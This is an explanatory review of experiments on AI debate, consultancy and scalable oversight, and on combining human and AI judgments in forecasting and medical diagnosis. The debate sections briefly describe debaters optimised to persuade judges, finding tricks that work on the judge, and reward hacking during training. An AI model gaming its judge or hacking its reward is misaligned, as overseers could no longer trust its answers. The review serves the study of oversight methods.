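Consultancy is debate with one debater removed, so comparing the two is a leave-one-out test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran all three conditions with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote from the stories, but the judges had not read them.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | First AI adds | Second AI adds |
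|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 18 points | 10 points |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 6 points | 22 points |

The test is not perfectly controlled, because a consultant also answers questions and may write twice as much as each debater, which keeps the total length the same.

Before the experimenters assign the sides, the two debaters are interchangeable, so each one's Shapley value is half the total improvement, or 14 points with either kind of judge. Each debater's leave-one-out contribution is 10 points with human judges, where the debaters were partial substitutes. It is 22 points with the AI judge, where they were complements because one debater was of little use without the other.

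An advisor's credit changes a lot once we know which side the advisor argued for. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories with skilled human debaters. Judges were right about 50% of the time at the start and 84% of the time after a debate. With a single consultant, they were right 74% of the time overall. That figure fell to 60% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the consultant argued for the right one.

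| Debater | Leave-one-out contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the right answer | 84 − 60 = 24 points | 31 points |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | 84 − 88 = −4 points | 3 points |

By these figures, the judge would do better without the debater on the wrong side, but an organizer who could identify that debater would already know the answer. In practice, the organizer can only remove a debater without knowing which side is right, and that lowers accuracy from 84% to 74%. So it makes more sense to credit the two debaters equally, before anyone knows who was right.

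### Paying debaters to win

Michael and colleagues scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. They scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's side. If the judge ends at 80% for the correct answer, the debater on that side scores −0.32 and the opponent scores −2.32. If the opponent moves the judge back to 50%, the opponent's score rises to −1, while the judge's score before the penalty falls from −0.32 to −1.

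Rewarding both debaters for the judge's accuracy would remove this conflict, but a debater who thought its side was wrong would do best to concede. The judge would then not hear that side's case, even when it was right. Unlike a reward for winning, which needs only the judge's verdict, this reward also requires an answer key, which an organizer won't have for the hard questions that debate is meant to settle.

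That reward seems to make the judge more accurate only when the AI has an opponent. Khan and colleagues made their AI systems more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when two AIs debated, but less accurate when a single AI consultant argued alone. The selection improved debaters more at defending correct answers than wrong ones.

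That result may depend on the verified quotations, which made evidence harder to invent. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judges became less accurate. Selecting arguments is also milder than training a model to win, because training gives the model more opportunity to discover tricks that work on the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate during training. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge stayed more reliable when an opponent replied to the first debater, and more reliable still when the first debater could respond. With a normal judge, letting the first debater respond made no difference.

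### When an opponent helps

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked the text they needed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and even then debate did not help the weakest judge.

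Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

The opponent's overall contribution then depends on how often the AI is right. On the questions with a hidden text, the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, so to improve accuracy overall, an opponent had to help more than seven times as much on each wrong answer as it hurt on each right one. It helped less than that, and judges were more accurate without it. An organizer might still want the opponent if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may when the verdicts are used to train the AI.

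Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct, with or without a critic. The critic was free to agree. They gave equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

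| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The critic helped only in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In those pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. Standalone accuracy therefore predicted the critic's contribution better than it often does when judgments are averaged. This pattern is tentative because there were only five pairs.

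The judge also has to check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the pairs where the critic helped, its first message provided nearly all the gain, so an organizer could save money by leaving out the rebuttals.

### People and AI models as judges

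In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

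| Judge and condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
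| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy rose 16 points with debate and did not improve with consultancy, but the evidence that a second debater helps is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, and if some of its first answers were unlucky guesses, its accuracy would probably have risen anyway. After the sessions, the debate group was ahead by 9 points. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the standard error of that difference is roughly 7.6 points.

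The AI judges gained less from debate than people did, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Most were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so an organizer who wanted the best verdict on these questions would have done better just to ask one of the stronger models. Debate can also make a judge much less accurate. Gemma-3-4B started well above chance and ended slightly below it.

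Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three commercial models. The judges were supposed to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

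Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer, and their members' accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Discussion among language models

Discussion may improve forecasts more when they come from different language models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one model. The group's forecast was the median of the three. The table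 gives the log loss of the group's forecast, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, each with separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies, same background information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
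| Copies, each with separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The statistically significant gain is about 4%, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm did not correct for running four tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The contrast between different models and copies of the same model is somewhat stronger evidence. With the same background information, their changes differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

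The models probably did not gain by sharing facts, since the background information made no significant difference to their forecasts even before the discussion. A more likely explanation is that copies of the same model make similar errors, so they have few of each other's errors to correct.

### Voting without discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and logic, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of discussion.

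| Average accuracy on seven tests | One copy | Vote without discussion | Best result with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting alone did better than any form of discussion tested. For Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best-scoring form of discussion was right 76% of the time. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and that form of discussion averaged 73.4%.

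Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. In their model, each agent treats the answers it sees as evidence and becomes more confident in an answer the more often it appears. If the group's average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, the agent's expected belief after the discussion equals its belief before it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right. Each agent's belief is like a bag holding three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. An agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so the expected share of right balls stays at 60%.

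A majority vote before the discussion would be right 68% of the time. After one round, it would be right about 67% of the time, because all five agents have reacted to the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. Discussion can therefore make a vote slightly less accurate even when the average agent's accuracy doesn't change.

Discussion would help if right answers influenced the agents more than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires already knowing the correct answer. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, reached at most 76.3%, still just below a vote without discussion.

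Both studies found that copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. They appear to conflict about groups that mix different models. Choi and colleagues extend their theorem to these groups and show that the group's overall belief in the right answer again does not tend to rise. But the theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. Schneider and Schramm asked their models to criticize one another's reasoning, so a good argument could have more influence than a bad one.

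Some of the gain could also have come from combining the forecasts differently. If discussion moves forecasts of 50%, 55% and 90% to their average, the group's median rises from 55% to 65%. Averaging the original forecasts without discussion would also give 65%. Copies' forecasts usually start closer together, so this would affect them less. Comparing the forecast after discussion with both the median and the average of the original forecasts would help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of averaging.

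Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges also suggest that discussion works better among different models. Discussion raised members' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of the same model. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one in the panels of copies (16.5% against 8.6%), but gave up a wrong answer more often in the mixed panels (27.8% against 11.1%).

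The judges in the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Carro and colleagues did not have these panels vote without discussion, which might have worked just as well.

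## Adding AI systems to groups of physicians

A formula can combine the judgments of people and AI models without any discussion. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. The vignettes came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on such cases. About 3,700 physicians had submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses, which are lists of possible diagnoses ranked from most to least likely. The researchers gave the same vignettes to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

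### Turning many lists into one

Physicians and models can describe the same disease in different words, so the lists need a common vocabulary before anyone can combine them. The method has four steps:

1. Match each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a medical terminology that groups synonyms under one code. Software found an exact match for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and assigned the rest to the entry closest in meaning.
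2. Give each diagnosis 1 point if it is first on a list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.
3. Multiply the points by the weight of the physician or model that made the list.
4. Add up the points for each diagnosis and rank the totals.

Suppose two physicians, each with a weight of 1, and a model with a weight of 1.5 all rank different wrong diagnoses first and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, second. Histoplasmosis gets half of each weight, or 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75 points. The model's first choice gets 1.5 points and each physician's gets 1, so histoplasmosis tops the combined list although none of the three ranked it first.

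Zöller and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. Every weight starts at 1, and each correct diagnosis raises it by the share of the group that was wrong. In a group of five, being the only one right adds 0.8, while being right along with everyone else adds nothing. Like Mann and Helbing's minority reward, this rule gives more weight to advisors who are right when others are wrong. All physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

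### How accurate each kind of group was

The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the top five.

| Who made the diagnosis | Right diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| One physician, on average | 51% |
| One model | 45% to 65% |
| All five models | 72% |
| Five physicians | 78% |
| One physician and the best model | between 65% and 76% |
| Five physicians and the best model | between 78% and 85% |

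The lower limits of the ranges for the mixed groups follow from the study's findings that adding a physician improved every model and that adding the best model improved physician groups of every size. The upper limits count every case in which either the physicians or the models had the right diagnosis in their top five. The models listed the right diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician missed, so a physician and one model could reach at most 51% + 0.51 × 49%, or about 76%.

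Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, Llama 2, generally improved physician groups slightly, although it was less accurate than the average physician. The most accurate model produced the largest gain, so standalone accuracy was a good guide to which model to add. However, comparing standalone accuracy was a poor way to judge whether physicians were still useful, because four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician and all of them did better when combined with a physician.

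### Different mistakes

The main reason is that physicians often listed correct diagnoses that the models missed. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, a single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and most often put it first. A group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65% of these cases.

These errors are still far from independent. If they were independent, physicians would list the right diagnosis 51% of the time when a model had missed it, just as they do on any other case. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that some cases are hard for both physicians and models.

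When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis. Two models did so more often. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can differ widely, while correct answers share one code. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence that a diagnosis is correct than it would be on a yes-or-no question, where any two people who are wrong must agree.

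### What each model added to the others

*Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the accuracy of all 31 possible combinations of the five models. These figures are enough to calculate exact leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values, if an empty group is assigned an accuracy of 0%.

| Model | Top-five accuracy alone | Leave-one-out contribution | Shapley value |
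|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.0% | 3.1 points | 18.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 62.7% | 1.3 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Large | 57.1% | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 55.4% | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.8% | 0.1 | 9.7 |

Mistral Large was the third most accurate model alone, but removing it did not make the group less accurate. Gemini Pro was less accurate alone but contributed slightly more to the group. The difference of 0.6 points is only about 13 cases, so the order of the bottom three is uncertain.

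The Shapley values greatly overstate how useful Llama 2 was to the full group. About 9.0 of its 9.7 points come from the orders in which it enters first and is credited with its entire solo score. A hospital that already had the other four models would gain almost nothing by adding it.

Adding the other four models to Claude 3 Opus would help a physician who considers the whole list of possible diagnoses, but not one who acts only on the first suggestion. All five models together put the right diagnosis first in 48.2% of cases, compared with 48.7% for Claude 3 Opus alone.

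### Limits and newer tests

The study used written cases in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to report. Editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains they measured as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from adding a physician, so physicians might add less to today's models. No physician saw a model's answer, which kept the judgments independent but meant the study could not test how physicians would react to one.

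Newer studies let physicians and AI systems influence each other. The trade article *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a test on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Physicians did better after seeing a strong model's output, and models did better after seeing physicians' lists. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that an AI agent helped physicians most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where they were least accurate alone. Physicians also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the agent's wrong one.

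*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that participants' mistakes became less alike when they consulted the same AI system, although one might expect the reverse. Without AI, participants were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. Votes would have reached 75.6% if the participants' errors had been independent. AI help during the task nearly halved a measure of shared errors, from 47.1 to 25.7, and voting then improved accuracy by more than it had without AI. The AI may have corrected the mistakes that most people made, leaving mainly individual ones.

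### When adding people to models does not help

Physicians are skilled at diagnosis, and a mixed group has less to gain from people who are barely better than chance. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared how well people and language models could tell genuine news headlines from altered ones, in which researchers had swapped groups such as men and women.

| Judges | One alone | Majority vote |
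|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 61.1% |
| Language models | 61% | 65.2% |

The people made more varied mistakes than the models did. On a scale where 0 means that two judges' successes and failures are unrelated and 1 is the maximum similarity, pairs of people averaged 0.39 and pairs of models 0.86. But with simple averaging and randomly chosen models, small mixed groups were less accurate than groups of models alone. Each added person made the group's mistakes more varied but lowered its members' average accuracy, and the gain from variety outweighed that loss only in larger groups.

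Mixed groups did outperform even groups of strong models when the models were chosen by their scores on a general knowledge test, though mixed groups stopped improving beyond about four members. Weighting each member by its past performance on similar headlines helped mixed groups further, because they then relied on people mainly where people were reliable.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Setting weights requires a record of past performance, which many clinics lack. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie.

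Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the AI is right. If all the judgments are independent, the tree is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

With h = m = 0.8, the tree is right in 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 89.6% of cases. The first person and the AI disagree in 32% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.32 human decisions per case. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, is also right 89.6% of the time but needs an average of 2.32 human decisions.

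The accuracy of the tree minus that of the three-person vote is 2h(1 − h)(m − h), so the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a person. The tree is also more accurate than the AI alone if m is below h²/[h² + (1 − h)²], which is about 94% when h = 0.8.

Both results depend on errors being independent. If the AI errs exactly where the first person errs, the two never disagree, nobody calls the second person, and accuracy stays at 80%.

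Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether offenders would be rearrested. It beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, because the people's and AI's errors overlapped too much, given how accurate the AI was.

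An organization might accept that loss because it wants a person to be responsible for every decision. It can also adjust how readily the AI calls a case positive. In cancer screening, an AI set to flag more lesions would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm would stand only if at least one person agreed with it.

### Independent judgment compared with advice

Hospitals more often use AI as an advisor, whose suggestion a physician can accept or reject. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing 41,809 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and physicians looking for lesions during colonoscopies.

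The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Share of all cases | Right after advice | Right after a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

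People mostly kept their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. A tiebreaker had no first answer to keep. The tree gained about 7.8 points in the first row and lost about 4.3 in the second. It had a net gain because the AI was right more often than not.

The tree had one advantage in this comparison because it used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Two people who each received advice might also have done better than one. Berger and colleagues built the trees from decisions that people had already made alone, so the results could differ in a live test if tiebreakers knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

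How well the tree works also depends on who breaks the ties. In five datasets, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties, but about 1 point worse when the tiebreaker came from their own third. A clinic could therefore reserve its senior physicians for disagreements.

Four of the datasets also included advice with an explanation, in 16 versions altogether. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three where it was less accurate came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so a tiebreak was little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula above, a tree with these accuracies would be right about 70% of the time, so it would have been better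 to follow the AI's advice more often.

### One AI, several contributions

The same AI can therefore add very different amounts to the same person's judgment. Suppose the AI and the person are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, and people respond to advice at the rates in the table above.

| How the group settles a disagreement | Accuracy | Gain over the first person alone |
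|---|---|---|
| It tosses a coin | 80.0% | 0 points |
| The first person reconsiders after seeing the AI's answer | 82.2% | 2.2 |
| A second person decides independently | 89.6% | 9.6 |

The last rule uses an extra person, but the gain does not come from that person alone. Without the AI, two people who toss a coin when they disagree are right 80% of the time, so the AI's leave-one-out contribution to the pair is the full 9.6 points. If three people already vote, adding the same AI as a fourth voter and breaking ties with a coin toss leaves accuracy at 89.6%, so the AI's contribution is zero.

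## One person with an AI advisor

Most people who use an AI advisor read its answer and then make up their own minds, so the aggregation rule is the person's judgment rather than a vote or an average. That rule differs between people and changes with practice. Evaluators can't rerun it on saved answers, as they could with an average, so they have to test people both with and without the AI.

The first tests of one person with an AI advisor were discouraging. A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found complementarity in only 30% of cases, and teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than their better member.

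A team can fail this test even though the AI helps. If a person alone is right 60% of the time, an AI alone is right 90% of the time, and the two together are right 80% of the time, the AI's leave-one-out contribution is 20 percentage points and the person's is −10.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, attribute this to the difficulty of predicting when a very complex system will be wrong. Suppose a steady AI is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. An uneven AI is right on all routine cases, which make up 70% of the total, and on half of the unusual ones, so it is right 85% of the time overall. A user who is right 80% of the time and can recognize unusual cases will decide those and leave the routine ones to the uneven AI. Together they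 will be right 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 94% of the time. With the steady AI, the user can't tell when to step in, so the best they can do is follow it and be right 90% of the time.

In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions made their diagnoses worse in some circumstances. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information, and offers a general theory of when advice helps.

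### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

Let H be what a person knows and A the AI's advice. Amin and colleagues define v(H) as the reduction in expected error from using H as well as possible, compared with deciding on no information. They define v(A) in the same way for the advice alone, and v(A, H) for the two together. The AI's marginal value to this person is

v(A given H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

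This is the most the advice could add. What it does add is

realized benefit = v(A given H) − penalty for imperfect use

For the Brier score, the penalty is the average squared distance between the probability the person reports and the best probability given both H and A. Suppose a person's own information supports a 50% probability for an event, and the AI's advice justifies moving to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. Perfect use of the advice would lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24, a marginal value of 0.01.

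| The person moves to | Penalty | Realized benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0125 |

The person who overreacts would have done better without the advice, even though the advice was sound. The formula assumes that people use their own information perfectly when they work alone. If they don't, an AI can also help by correcting how they use that information.

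### Why standalone value is a poor guide

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of an AI's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. A patient flagged by one of them has only a 6.5% chance of being ill if the other's result is unknown, and a second flag raises that to 83.1%.

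To turn this into a value, suppose treating an ill patient earns 1 point, treating a healthy one loses 1 point, and the physician treats only when illness is more likely than not. The table shows how the AI's value changes with the share of patients who are ill.

| Patients who are ill | AI's errors | AI's value alone, per 1,000 patients | AI's value to the physician | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
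| 10% | Same as the physician's | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Independent | 61 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5% | Independent | 0.65 | 6.6 | about 10 |
| 0.1% | Independent | 0 | 0.39 | no limit |

When 10% of patients are ill, one flag is enough to justify treatment, so an independent AI adds only the cases that the physician missed. When 0.1% are ill, neither flag justifies treatment alone, so the AI is useful only alongside the physician. The two flags are then complements, like the coins in the market example. The AI has the same error rates in every row, so an accuracy benchmark would give it the same score in each.

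### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and an AI is weaker evidence when both relied on the same facts. The mistake of treating related evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and an X-ray raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI that has read the same X-ray also reports 80%. A physician who treats this as independent confirmation multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The correct probability is still 80%, so the AI's report, though accurate, worsens the physician's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

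Amin and colleagues build a model of this in which the person and the AI each draw on a common pool of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let p, h and a be the strength of prior knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues, each measured as one divided by the variance of the error it would leave. With T = p + h + a, the expected squared errors are:

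- Person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- Person who neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T²

The term 1/T is the error that would remain if all the evidence were independent, and the other term is the error added by overlap. Suppose p and h are both 1, the AI is half as strong as the person, and the person already has 85% of the AI's clues. The person's expected error is 0.50 alone and 0.536 with the advice. Using the advice perfectly would have lowered it to about 0.496.

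Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI gets stronger. The table gives the AI's strength relative to the person's, with p and h again equal to 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

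Overlap is low when it is below 50%. Most of the AI's evidence is then new, and even a weak AI helps. The line between middle and high overlap depends on how much the person knows, and here it is 75%. In all three patterns, a strong enough AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts. This would never happen with a person who used the advice perfectly. Amin and colleagues therefore think better user training, and interfaces that separate new information from shared information, could keep people useful for longer.

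The model also predicts that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. If so, a better score on a standalone benchmark would not make the AI's advice less redundant.

### Fixed advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. Its 1,621 participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some worked alone, and others first saw an AI's answer and confidence, in most cases with an explanation. The AI was a simple classifier, and participants could not ask it questions.

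| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Best possible choice between the two | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the available gain realized | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| Effect of advice when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
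| Effect of advice when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with the AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone on all three tasks. But on each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than unaided people. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample of possible questions, the advantage over the better of unaided people and the AI alone remained for the reviews but not for the 20 logic questions.

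The available gain in the table is larger than v(A given H) because it assumes that users take the AI's answer exactly when it is right, which they could know only with hindsight. Users therefore probably realized more than 38%, 36% and 21% of the gain they could have achieved with the information they had.

The last two rows also show how much the benefit depends on the AI's error rate. If users kept responding to advice in the same way, it would start to do harm once the AI's accuracy fell below about 63% on book reviews, 54% on beer reviews, and 37% on the logic questions. Users who are already good at a task gain less from correct advice, so the advice has to be more reliable to help them.

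### Conversations with a chatbot

Users can question a chatbot, ask for its reasoning and try again. Riedl and Weidmann's main data come from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The two models differed by 32 points when working alone, but the teams using them differed by about six.

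Users also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, unlike those who got fixed advice. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that people and chatbots can work out answers together that neither would have reached separately. The evidence is not conclusive. A question counted as unsolvable if the AI was right less than half the time when tested alone, so the AI could still have given some users the right answer, especially in reply to a good prompt.

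Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, used 2,199 cases from the same dataset to test an extended version of Amin and colleagues' model. In each case, a person answered a question, consulted the AI and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal user would.

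The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, but were not enough to determine how aware people were of the overlap. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. Overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The difference between the two AIs suggests that overlap varies more than the simple model implies.

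Distrust can be useful. In Kong and colleagues' version of the model, a weak AI can harm a fully trusting person who neglects correlation once the overlap exceeds 50%. If the person gives the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight, harm becomes possible only when the overlap exceeds about 86%.

People's distrust of GPT-4o, though, lowered their accuracy. When their first answers differed from GPT-4o's, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated user who weighed the person's confidence against GPT-4o's record on each question followed it 92% of the time, which raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because real users could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad arguments.

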